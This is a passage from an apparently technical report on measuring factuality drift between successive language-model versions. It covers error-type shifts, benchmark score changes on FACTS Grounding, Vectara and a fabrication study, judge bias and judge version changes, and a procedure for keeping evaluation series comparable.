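A change in the kind of error also counts as factuality drift, even if the error rate stays constant. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each fail 50 of 1,000 questions. The old version's failures are 30 contradictions of the text and 20 unsupported additions, while the new version's are 15 contradictions and 35 additions. A test of the overall rate would not detect this change. The new version is better for readers who mind contradictions more than additions, but a company that must not add anything to a contract might prefer the old one.

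The remedy is to run the paired test separately for each kind of error, using all 1,000 questions each time. If 10 contradictions appear in both versions, 20 only in the old version and 5 only in the new one, McNemar's test gives p of about 0.003. The evaluator should choose the categories beforehand and correct for their number, because a search through a dozen types of error will often find an apparent change by chance.

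An overall score can hide a change for a similar reason. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, training on harmful data clearly shifted two of seven dimensions of a model's behaviour, but the overall score across all seven did not change. The experiment concerned traits such as self-interest, not faithfulness, but averaging would dilute a change in one kind of unsupported claim in the same way.

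Changes in the mix of error types are harder to measure than changes in the error rate, because only the failed answers can be used. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that additions made up 46% of the errors in summaries by a small model, OLMo 7B, based on 50 samples that researchers coded by hand. If each sample contributed one error, the 95% margin is about 14 points either way. With 50 errors from each of two versions, the share of additions would have to differ by about 20 points to be statistically significant. For a model that fails 5% of the time, collecting 50 errors takes about 1,000 answers.

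Mislabelled errors shrink the measured difference further. In the example with 50 failures per version, contradictions fall from 60% of the errors to 30%. If a checker confuses the two kinds of error in 20% of cases, it will report a fall from 56% to 38%, and comparing the two sets of failures gives a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.003. That much confusion is realistic, since Pham and colleagues found that even their best checker was worse at classifying errors than at detecting them. A person can read 100 failures in a day or two, so labelling them is a good use of a limited budget for human labels.

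*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, which tests questions that the supplied text only partly answers, shows how much the mix of errors can change. Without instructions to stay within the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the missing parts from its own knowledge and added unsupported claims to parts that the text did cover. The stricter of two judges counted roughly 170 errors of the first kind and 140 of the second. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer only from the text reduced these to about 4 and 43.

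Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations. For example, the text said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model answered a question about using one with a flat "No". The judges and the paper's author also disagreed most about these errors. An update that had the same effect as that sentence would make a model much more faithful, but most of its remaining errors would be the kind that checkers are worst at finding.

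## What comparisons of successive versions have found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of two versions of a model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and medical exam questions, but did not involve supplied texts. Most later comparisons that do use supplied texts come from leaderboards, which publish a score for each model but seldom the answers that were scored.

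### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the most quoted result, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Many readers took the result to mean that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed this. The paper's first version tested only primes, and they pointed out that the June model called almost every number composite. In the revised paper's figures, the June model called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper prints the sum as 99.7%), so it was right about only 2.4% of the primes but would have scored almost perfectly on a test of only composite numbers.

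GPT-4 still did worse on the balanced set, but mostly because it had stopped writing out its reasoning. In March, its replies averaged 638 characters and worked through the possible divisors. In June, they averaged 4 characters because the model did not follow the instruction to reason and gave only a verdict. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points instead of 33.

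In the task closest to answering from a text, the models had to look up and combine several facts to answer each question. GPT-4 did better on it in June and GPT-3.5 did worse. However, answers had to match the reference answer exactly, so a change in phrasing could have produced either result.

Chen and colleagues suspect that worse instruction-following explains many of the changes. That would matter for faithfulness, since a model that stops following "think step by step" might also stop following "answer only from the text". They chose their tasks to show that large changes can happen, not to estimate the size of a typical change. They also cite ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found mostly small shifts, under 5%, on common benchmarks.

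### Long answers from a document

The scores of OpenAI's models on FACTS Grounding, where higher is better, have risen, fallen and risen again. In the results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 45.6%, GPT-5 69.6% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the top score, 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. The table shows the pairs for which Cheng and colleagues give margins of error.

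| Older version | Newer version | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: 45.6 ± 2.3 | GPT-5: 69.6 ± 2.1 | +24.0 | 20.9 to 27.1 |
| GPT-5: 69.6 ± 2.1 | GPT-5.1: 50.0 ± 2.3 | −19.6 | −22.7 to −16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: 74.2 ± 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro: 69.0 ± 2.1 | −5.2 | −8.1 to −2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1: 54.8 ± 2.4 | Claude Opus 4.5: 62.1 ± 3.3 | +7.3 | 3.2 to 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: 56.1 ± 2.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking: 61.8 ± 2.3 | +5.7 | 2.4 to 9.0 |

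The intervals in the last column were calculated as if the two scores were independent. Pairing the answers by prompt would probably narrow them, but all five already exclude zero. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so in both pairs where the newer version did worse, the older version was a judge or closely related to one.

The differences within the two Claude pairs may also reflect more than the change of version. Opus 4.5 has a margin of error of 3.3 points, which is wider than most of the other models' and about what 830 prompts would produce. The full test has 1,719 prompts, so Opus 4.5 may have answered only the public or private half. If so, the two Opus versions were not tested on the same set of prompts. In the Sonnet pair, only the newer model is labeled as using thinking, so part of its gain may come from that setting.

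Gemini 3 Pro's lower score on documents is easy to miss because the model ranked first in the FACTS suite overall, averaging 68.8 across four tests, compared with 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its gains in searching the web (63.9 to 83.8) and answering from memory (63.2 to 76.4) more than offset the drop.

Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, may have declined further. The Aggregate Digest gives its average as 67.71%, its search score as 85.56% and its memory score as 78.93%. If the average still weights the same four tests equally, the document and image scores must add up to 106.35, nearly nine points below Gemini 3 Pro's total of 115.1. These figures don't show how much of the drop was on documents.

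GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on all four tests. Answering from memory, it scored 43.2%, down from 55.8%, and with search it scored 62.4%, down from 77.7%. All four of its scores are closer to those of GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, than to those of GPT-5. Running GPT-5.1 with its reasoning off or turned down would produce this pattern, and GPT-5.2's high score makes a lasting loss of ability less likely. Whether the fall counts as factuality drift depends on the comparison. A company that changed only the model name in its software would have received less faithful answers, which would be drift for that company. But the fall would be little evidence of what GPT-5.1 could do at a higher reasoning setting.

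These changes are also hard to convert into numbers of unfaithful answers. On the labelled answers that Cheng and colleagues used to choose the judges, the two judges together passed an average of 78% of grounded answers and 42% of ungrounded ones. If those rates held for every model, no model could score below 42% except by giving evasive answers. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Some of their answers may have been evasive, but the judges probably also passed a smaller share of these models' ungrounded answers. The usual correction for judges' error rates would turn Gemini's 5-point fall into a 14-point one, but there is little reason to trust that figure.

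The change between the two Gemini versions is larger than chance would explain, and the prompts and judges were the same. However, the comparison lacks human labels for both versions and a count of evasive answers. The change is probably factuality drift, but its size is uncertain.

### Questions about things that are not there

Roig's 2026 study of generated documents is better suited to comparing versions, because a program scores the answers and the models have public weights, which a provider can't change without notice. The table shows four model families. Each fabrication rate is again the model's lowest across the temperatures tested. The second column shows how often each model found a fact that was in a single document, at the temperature that gave the model its best overall accuracy.

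| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.1% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 95.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.2% | 26.5% | 30.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 96.6% | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
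| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.1% | 9.7% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 41.7% | 53.9% | Not tested |

GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is the clearest published case of a model family becoming less faithful. At 32,000 tokens and temperature zero, GLM 4.5 fabricated 1.6% of the time on NVIDIA hardware and GLM 4.6 8.7% of the time. On AMD hardware the rates were 1.9% and 7.0%. GLM 4.7 did worse still. If the rates are based on 126 questions, the NVIDIA figures correspond to 2 fabrications for GLM 4.5 and about 11 for GLM 4.6. Even if GLM 4.6 corrected both of GLM 4.5's errors, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

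This pair fits the definition of factuality drift about as well as any published pair. Both versions answered the same questions under the same scoring rule, and the change appeared on two kinds of hardware. The size of the change is less certain because all the questions come from one generated collection, and fabrication rates vary between question sets.

From GLM 4.6 to GLM 4.7, the fabrication rate more than doubled at 32,000 tokens, fell slightly at 128,000 and fell by 23 percentage points at 200,000. Even after that drop, GLM 4.7 invented nearly half of its answers to the questions that test for fabrication at 200,000 tokens. An average over all lengths would not show that a company with short document collections would see more fabrication with the newer version, while one with very long collections would see less.

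DeepSeek V3.1 did better than V3 on every measure. At temperature zero on NVIDIA hardware, fabrication fell from 28.9% to 6.4%, and V3.1 found more of the facts in the text. This also counts as factuality drift, because the definition includes improvements.

On AMD hardware, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens, and the rate was exactly the same at three different temperatures. Roig suspects the serving software, because the AMD machines ran a version from October 2025 and the NVIDIA machines ran one about two months newer. If that is right, updating the software cut fabrication by 8 points with no change in the model's weights. That is more than the 7-point difference between GLM 4.5 and 4.6 on NVIDIA hardware. An evaluator who tested an old model on old software and a new model on new software could not tell whether the model or the software had caused a change of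 this size.

MiniMax's models show no clear trend. M2.1 fabricated slightly less than M2 at 32,000 tokens and slightly more at 128,000, and each difference is only a few questions. Two servers with the same hardware gave fabrication rates 2.4 points apart for one Qwen model, so differences this small need more evidence before they can be attributed to the change of version.

### Summaries

Two tests of summarization and document answering can produce opposite rankings of successive versions. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives a hallucination rate of 15.85% for GPT-4o from November 2024 and 11.94% for its successor, GPT-4.1. On Vectara's original leaderboard, the rates were 1.5% for GPT-4o and 2.0% for GPT-4.1.

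Neither result is strong enough to establish factuality drift, and the two versions may be equally faithful. The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles, so the difference there was about 5 summaries. The poster's percentages are consistent with 511 answers per model, of which 81 were hallucinated for GPT-4o and 61 for GPT-4.1. If these are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from slightly below zero to 8 percentage points.

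On its newer leaderboard, Vectara reported a hallucination rate of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro shortly after the model's release. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a much smaller and older model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. As in the FACTS result, Google's best reasoning model was not its most faithful. But Flash Lite is not Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor, so the gap between them doesn't measure change between successive versions.

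Several other reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, also had rates above 10%. Vectara had earlier reported that R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek V3. The two are useful to compare because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model to reason, so they differ mainly in later training.

### Why a newer version can score lower

A FACTS score can fall for reasons other than factuality drift. A new version has drifted if it makes more unsupported claims, whether because it reasons more or because it ignores the instruction to keep to the text. But its score can also fall because the judges are biased against its style, or because it gives more evasive answers, which lower the score without adding unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues calculate a score before disqualifying evasive answers, and publishing that score for each version would show how much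 of a fall evasive answers explain.

### Longer answers

Because FACTS scores whole answers, extra length alone can lower a score. For the Gemini pair, a modest increase would be enough. If Gemini 3 Pro's claims were exactly as reliable as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and errors were independent, 24% more claims per answer would lower the score from 74.2% to 69.0%. GPT-5.1 would need 91% more claims per answer than GPT-5 to explain its fall. (Both figures ignore judge errors and evasive answers.)

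Length is therefore a plausible explanation for Gemini but a less plausible one for GPT-5.1. Large changes in length do happen, as when GPT-4's replies to the prime-number questions became more than 150 times shorter in three months.

An evaluator can test this explanation by splitting both versions' answers into claims and comparing the failure rates per claim. If length is the whole cause, those rates will be equal even though the rate per answer has drifted, and the new failures will mostly be in answers that became longer. Length can't explain the GLM result, because those questions ask for a single detail and one invented detail counts as a failure.

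### Fewer refusals

A version that declines less often has more chances to be wrong. Vectara's leaderboard leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, but it also publishes answer rates, which readers can compare to see whether one version declined less often than the other.

The effect should be much weaker on FACTS, because a model that starts answering requests it used to evade can lose points only where its evasive answers had passed the lenient check. Fewer refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the drop in Gemini's or GPT-5.1's score.

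A model's results on answerable questions help show whether its results on questions the text doesn't answer reflect caution or skill. Llama 3.3 70B invented fewer answers than Llama 3.1 70B, but its score for finding facts in the documents was 9.5 points lower. It looks more cautious, or worse at reading, and not simply more faithful. DeepSeek V3.1 improved on both kinds of question, so caution alone can't explain its gains. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 found about as many facts as GLM 4.6 but invented many more answers, so its greater willingness to answer brought little benefit.

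*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses a more direct check, comparing one model at two levels of reasoning on questions without supplied texts. It selects the questions on which only one of the two replies was a hallucination, then counts how many of the other replies were correct and how many were refusals. The same check would work for two versions of a model. If the old version mostly declined the questions that the new one gets wrong, the new version has become more likely to attempt an answer. If the old version mostly answered them correctly, the new one has become worse at using the text.

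That check matters because the effect of reasoning on refusals may differ between models. In the same experiments, longer thinking reduced hallucinations for Grok 3 mini and a small model derived from DeepSeek R1, but increased them for GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### More reasoning

A model that reasons at length may draw conclusions that the text doesn't quite support. DeepSeek R1's result on Vectara's test and the high rates of unsupported claims from other reasoning models there fit this idea. The FACTS scores don't fit it well. Both GPT-5 and o3 reason before answering, but GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, and o3 scored 9 points lower than GPT-4.1.

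Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found a similar conflict within one study. They had GPT-4.1 summarize texts from eight datasets, including news stories, dialogues, scientific papers and chapters of novels. They gave it either a plain prompt or one of eight prompts that made it reason in visible steps, such as planning the summary or criticizing and revising a draft. They also tested three models that reason internally, o1, o3 and GPT-5, and scored all the summaries with two trained checkers.

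GPT-5 was the most faithful model on average. With most of the reasoning prompts, GPT-4.1 wrote summaries that were closer to the human reference summaries but scored lower on faithfulness. Across all the methods, similarity to the references and faithfulness were negatively correlated (−0.69). When Yuan and Zhang gave a reasoning model a larger thinking budget, its summaries did not reliably improve and sometimes became less faithful, which they attribute to over-elaboration.

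The thinking-budget experiment is more useful for explaining a change between versions, because only the amount of reasoning changed. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides reasoning, so its lead doesn't show that reasoning made it more faithful. The evidence is limited because each configuration ran only once per document and the scores come from automatic checkers.

To find out whether reasoning explains a lower score, an evaluator would run both versions at several reasoning settings and read the new errors. If more reasoning is responsible, the gap should shrink at lower settings, and many of the new errors should be conclusions that go a little beyond the text. If GPT-5.1 lost points because it reasoned too little, raising the setting would close the gap. Gemini 3 Pro's drop in score might grow or disappear if both versions ran at matched settings.

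Matching settings is hard because providers can change how much a model reasons without changing its name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes such a change in a fixed version of a hosted model. In June, the model reasoned before 59% of its replies. In August, the configuration the study used to recover this behaviour made the model reason every time, but it produced only about 80% as much thinking as before. One component of the bias under study had halved, while a closely related one had stayed the same. The task was moral judgment, but a similar unannounced change could also affect answers from a supplied text.

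Other tests have also found that hosted models changed while their names stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Kirgis and others, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An evaluator therefore needs to record the date of each run and the amount of reasoning the model used, as well as the model's name.

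### Weaker obedience to the instruction

A model may interpret the supplied text correctly and still add facts from its training, and a model with more knowledge has more true facts to add. The FACTS scores for Gemini are consistent with this, because Gemini 3 Pro got much better at answering from memory but worse at answering from documents. The other pairs give this idea little support. GPT-5.1's scores fell on both measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on documents while its memory score dropped from 33.2% to 30.6%.

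The kind of error would help identify the cause. If the model is ignoring the instruction to use only the document, the new unsupported claims should mostly be true statements that the document doesn't contain. Misreading would produce claims that contradict the document, and invention would produce claims that are false or that nobody can confirm. Documents about invented people offer a second check. A version that gets worse on real documents but not on these is probably adding what it remembers. GLM got worse on documents about invented people, so it can't have remembered the names and figures it made up.

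A third check is to change the instruction. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, a good example from outside the study of faithfulness, compares versions of Claude as reviewers of research papers. When the prompt had no sentence on how to calibrate ratings, Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. With a sentence stating that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the figures were 92% and 12%. Replacing the long system prompt of the software that ran the models with a single line reduced the gap to 43 points, mainly by making Opus 4.6 stricter.

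Across all these changes, a given model's acceptance rate moved by at most 25 points, while the gap between the two versions never fell below 43 points. The difference between the versions was real, although the prompt affected its measured size.

An evaluator could test both versions with three prompts: one with no restriction, one that says "use only the text", and one that ends with a more forceful wording of that instruction. If the new version catches up with the old one under the forceful wording, it had become less responsive to the original instruction. This would still count as factuality drift under the original prompt, but users could fix it by adding a sentence to it. If the gap stays the same under every wording, a weaker response to the instruction is a poor explanation, and the evaluator should look for errors in reading or reasoning.

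### Judges that resemble the older version

In both FACTS pairs where the newer version scored lower, one of the judges belonged to the older version's generation. GPT-5 judged its own answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these judges score their own generation's style higher, the newer versions would lose points without being less faithful.

GPT-5's preference for its own answers is too small to be the main cause of GPT-5.1's lower score. GPT-5 is one of two judges, so it would have to pass its own answers about 39 points more often than equally faithful answers from GPT-5.1 to account for the whole 19.6-point fall. The average self-preference in the first version of the test was only about 3%. GPT-5.2's later score of 76.17% is also hard to explain if GPT-5 strongly prefers its own writing, assuming the leaderboard still used the same judges.

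For favouritism alone to explain Gemini 3 Pro's fall, one judge would need a bias of about 10 points. That is three times the average in the earlier test, though biases vary between judges and nobody has measured this judge's. Favouritism could well explain a point or two of the fall. The Claude pairs don't have this problem because neither judge comes from Anthropic.

The leaderboard's operators could test for favouritism without running any model again by publishing each judge's scores separately. If Gemini 2.5 Flash scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored them equally, the fall would probably come from the judge. If both judges scored Gemini 3 Pro lower by similar amounts, favouritism would be an unlikely cause, though both might still be penalising some harmless feature of its style. Human labels for both versions would settle that question.

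## When the test itself changes

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were at least tested with the same prompts and judges. Scores recorded over years are seldom all produced under the same conditions, because the test's maintainers eventually replace its judges, its documents or the software that runs the models. Any of these changes can alter the score of a model that has stayed the same.

### New judges

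FACTS Grounding is the clearest case. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on version 1, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). For version 2, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but used new judges with revised instructions, and the score fell to 74.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly the same model in both tests. Google DeepMind attributes the 87.8% score on version 1 to the 5 June 2025 preview. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post on the general release twelve days later, that the released model had "no changes from the 06-05 preview". Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on version 1 with Gemini 3 Pro's on version 2 would show a fall of nearly 19 points, from 87.8% to 69.0%, but the change of model accounts for only about 5 of them.

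Other models lost much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 74.2% | −13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 69.9% | −15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.1% | 56.1% | −23.0 |
| o3 | 69.9% | 36.2% | −33.7 |
| o4-mini | 62.1% | 29.3% | −32.8 |

The judges' results on the 320 human-labelled answers help explain this. The three old judges passed 96%, 85% and 77% of those answers, the two new ones 77% and 64%, and people 79%. On average, then, the old judges were too lenient and the new ones too strict. The old judges also passed ungrounded answers nearly as often as grounded ones. The difference between those two pass rates, t − f, averages only 0.13 for the old judges, compared with 0.36 for the new ones. The same real gap between two models should therefore come out almost three times as large under the new judges.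 The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 roughly doubled, from 18 points to 38, so much of o3's extra loss probably comes from errors that the old judges missed. (The judges that disqualify evasive answers changed too, and the models' reasoning settings may have differed.)

No single number converts old scores into new ones. Subtracting 14 points from every score would put o3 about 20 points too high. A straight line fitted to the five pairs is more accurate, but its estimate for o3 is still off by 4 points, which is as large as many of the changes between versions that an evaluator would want to detect.

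The revised instructions matter as much as the choice of judge, so an evaluator who keeps the same judge but edits its prompt is in effect using a different one. Cheng and colleagues describe their revision as slight, but on the same 320 answers GPT-5 passed 88% with the old instructions and 64% with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when they tried it as a judge, fell from 87% to 77%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, rising from 85% to 94%.

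### New documents and a new prompt

In November 2025, Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles on its leaderboard with more than 7,700. The new articles run up to 32,000 tokens, and about half are what Vectara calls high-complexity texts, such as a technical manual for a processor. Vectara made the change because the top models' scores on the old articles had become too close to tell the models apart.

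Vectara retested many of the older models and found hallucination rates "much higher than before". Even the lowest rate on the new leaderboard, 3.3%, is above GPT-4o's 1.5% on the old one. The higher rates don't show that the models got worse, because the new collection has more long articles and more complex ones. Vectara found that rates generally rise with an article's length and are consistently higher for complex articles.

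The prompt changed at the same time, most notably by adding the instruction not to infer, so we can't tell from the published rates how much of the rise comes from the articles. An evaluator could find out by having one model summarize both sets of articles with each prompt. If the model's rate is 2% with the old articles and the old prompt, 2.5% when only the prompt changes, and 7% when only the articles change, most of the rise comes from the articles.

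New documents can also reverse a comparison between versions. GLM 4.7 invented more answers than GLM 4.6 on Roig's short collections and fewer on the long ones, so replacing the short collections with the long ones would change the result from a decline to an improvement.

### New serving software

In Roig's 2026 study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4% of the time on AMD machines and only 6.4% on NVIDIA ones, possibly because of an older build of vLLM, the serving software. The hardware itself is an unlikely cause, because the anomaly appeared only at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000, the AMD machines gave ordinary rates of 7.7% to 9.8%, and no other model showed a comparable gap. Roig also mentions earlier measurements in which DeepSeek V3.1 seemed to do worse on the NVIDIA machines, but that difference did not recur once the vLLM versions matched. Confirming the software explanation would require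 running both builds on the same machines.

The NVIDIA machines ran the software build labeled "latest" in December 2025. Anyone who repeats the test with that label later may get a different build, so a useful record has to identify the exact one.

Such a change counts as factuality drift only if it affects the product. If a company updates the software behind its product, its customers receive different answers, and that is drift even though the model's weights are the same. Updating only the machine the company uses for testing isn't drift, because it changes the test without changing the product.

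### How judges change from version to version

A model used as a judge may change even when its version name stays the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had an AI agent try eleven ways of answering, such as working step by step. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the agent came to favour the approaches that won. Liu then measured how strongly the agent's preferences from text tasks carried over to tasks about images, with zero meaning no effect.

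In May 2026, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions and was never below 0.74. In June, under the same dated version name, it was exactly zero in all eight. On 27 June it was strong again, at about 1.0 to 1.25.

Liu attributes the June result to an unannounced update by OpenAI. That is possible, but the calls went through resellers, and the later June runs used a different reseller from the earlier ones. The exact zeros are also suspicious in a procedure with random choices. They could mean that the judge's verdicts never arrived and the agent's preferences stayed at their starting values. Liu discarded another GPT-4o run, which had zeros for both concentration of preferences and accuracy, as a data artefact. The experiment does show that the service behind one name gave opposite results within weeks, which someone with only the June figures would not have known.

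Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by using open-weight judges, whose weights they could freeze. They had an older and a newer version from each of three model families score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, although many people expect newer judges to be harsher. Gemma 4 was somewhat stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of specially chosen proposals, but on a wider sample the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

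The third pair is more worrying because Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. Its average score was higher than its predecessor's, so someone tracking only averages would have seen a slightly more lenient judge and missed that it had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model worked normally on code reviews.

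Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of failure. If a judge's scores have merely shifted, an evaluator can recalibrate them. If the judge now ranks the items differently, no conversion will work, and the old items need new scores. An evaluator should not use a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. In a test of support, the share of answers that a judge passes can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator has to compare the two judges' verdicts answer by answer and check some of them against human labels. Zhang and Yang estimate that such a diagnosis takes about 200 judge calls.

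*Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, the study of Claude versions as reviewers, separates a change in the judge from a change in the text that it judges. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each wrote critiques of the same 22 research papers. After the removal of all scores and recommendations, each version rated both sets of critiques, with the papers in view. The results in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* imply these shares of favourable ratings:

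| | Opus 4.6 as judge | Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 64% | 36% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 14% | 14% |
| Change in points | −50 | −23 |

Both judges score the newer critiques as more negative, but the change is more than twice as large in one judge's scores as in the other's. Having two judges each score the outputs of two versions is called cross-scoring. On the same set of critiques, Opus 5.5 was 14 points stricter than the other judge when their prompts included the papers, but 17 points more lenient when they didn't. So whether one judge is stricter than another can depend on what else is in the prompt.

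None of these three studies tested whether a text supports a claim. Rating a proposal or a paper leaves more room for taste than checking a figure against a contract, so the sizes of these shifts probably don't carry over. But the same warnings apply. Results can change under the same name, a newer judge may be harsher or more lenient, and an average can look normal when the judge has stopped working. Support scores also depend on the judge, since the old and new FACTS judges differed by about 16 points on the same answers. Cross-scoring can be used here unchanged.

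### Splitting an 11-point fall

Suppose a company publishes the percentage of answers that its judge passes, and this score falls from 80 to 69 in a month when both the model and the judge changed. The company saved the old model's answers, so it runs the new judge on them and gets 70. About 10 of the 11 points therefore come from the change of judge, and about 1 comes from the change of model.

Then someone runs the old judge on the new version's answers and gets 76.

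| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's answers | 80 | 70 |
| New version's answers | 76 | 69 |
| Change in points | −4 | −1 |

The 11-point fall can now be divided between the judge and the model in two ways. Changing the judge first attributes 10 points to the judge and 1 to the model. Changing the model first attributes 7 to the judge and 4 to the model. Neither order is more correct. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* averages the two, which here gives 8.5 points for the judge and 2.5 for the model. The average is convenient, but it hides that the model's change accounts for 4 points under the old judge and only 1 under the new one.

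The disagreement may be due to chance. If the test has 1,000 prompts and the judges disagree on 15% of each version's answers, the 95% margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 3.3 points, assuming the disagreements on the two versions are independent.

A difference between two judges' results may also mean that one judge is worse at telling good answers from bad. Suppose people would pass 85% of the old version's answers and 80% of the new version's, a fall of 5 points. An old judge that passes 92% of supported answers and 12% of unsupported ones would give the two versions pass rates of 80% and 76%. A new judge that passes 73% and 53% would give them 70% and 69%. The new judge is mostly just less accurate, though its lower pass rates make it look stricter, and it shows a fall of only 1 point instead of 5.

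Or both judges may be accurate but apply different rules. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers from the old version, 200 contradict the text and another 100 only add true claims that aren't in it. For the new version, the figures are 240 and 70. A judge that accepts true additions passes 80% of the old answers and 76% of the new ones, while a judge that rejects them passes 70% and 69%. In that case the mix of errors has drifted, and the company has to decide which kind matters more.

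A judge that favours its own model family would produce the same table. If the old judge comes from the same family as the old version and gives it 3 extra points, the old version's fair score was 77, and the model's score fell by 1 point under both judges.

The company can tell these explanations apart by having people label a sample of both versions' answers on which the judges disagree, without knowing which version wrote each answer. If many of the answers that only the new judge failed are supported, the new judge is inaccurate. If most of them contain true additions, the two judges follow different rules. Favouritism would make the old judge wrongly pass the old version's answers much more often than the new version's.

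### Keeping a series comparable

The company could do this only because it had saved the old answers and still had the old judge. A procedure that preserves both options might look like this:

1. Save every answer with its document, question and prompt, the date, the full name of the model version, the reasoning setting and the build of the serving software.
2. Fix the judge's version, instructions and settings. An open-weight judge stored on the evaluator's own machines is safest, because nobody else can alter or withdraw it.
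3. When the judge has to change, rescore the saved answers with the new judge, and run both judges on at least one new version before retiring the old one.
4. Keep a set of answers with human labels, called anchors, and have the current judge rescore them regularly.
5. Run an open-weight model with unchanged weights through the whole test each time, as a control.

Saved answers take little storage, and they may be the only way to score a model after its withdrawal. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page lists the model's retirement date as 16 October 2026. Once a model is retired, an evaluator can still apply a newer judge to its saved answers, but can't do much with the 87.8% alone.

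Together, these readings narrow down what changed.

| What changed | Saved answers and anchors, rescored | Control model, run again | Monitored model, run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitored model | Steady | Steady | May move |
| The judge or its instructions | May move | May move | May move |
| The documents or the prompt | Steady | May move | May move |
| The evaluator's serving software | Steady | May move | May move, if it runs on the same software |

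Unlike the other saved answers, the anchors have human labels, so when two judges disagree about an anchor, the labels show which judge is closer to people. The anchors need to include plenty of unsupported answers and resemble the answers that current versions write. The Gemma result, where the specially chosen proposals exaggerated the shift, is a reason not to rely on anchors alone. Adding a fresh batch of anchors from each new version is better than replacing the old ones, because replacing them would break the series again.

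The control's score will vary slightly even when nothing has changed, as one Qwen model's did between identical servers in Roig's study, so a small difference isn't evidence of a change in the test. An evaluator also shouldn't subtract the control's change from the monitored model's, because the same change in the test can affect two models by different amounts. The switch of FACTS judges lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 14 points and o3's by 34. A larger change in the control's score is better treated as a reason to go back to the saved answers. The control can't reveal a change in the software of the company hosting the monitored model, but that would count as drift, not as a change in the test.

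### Watching the judge continuously

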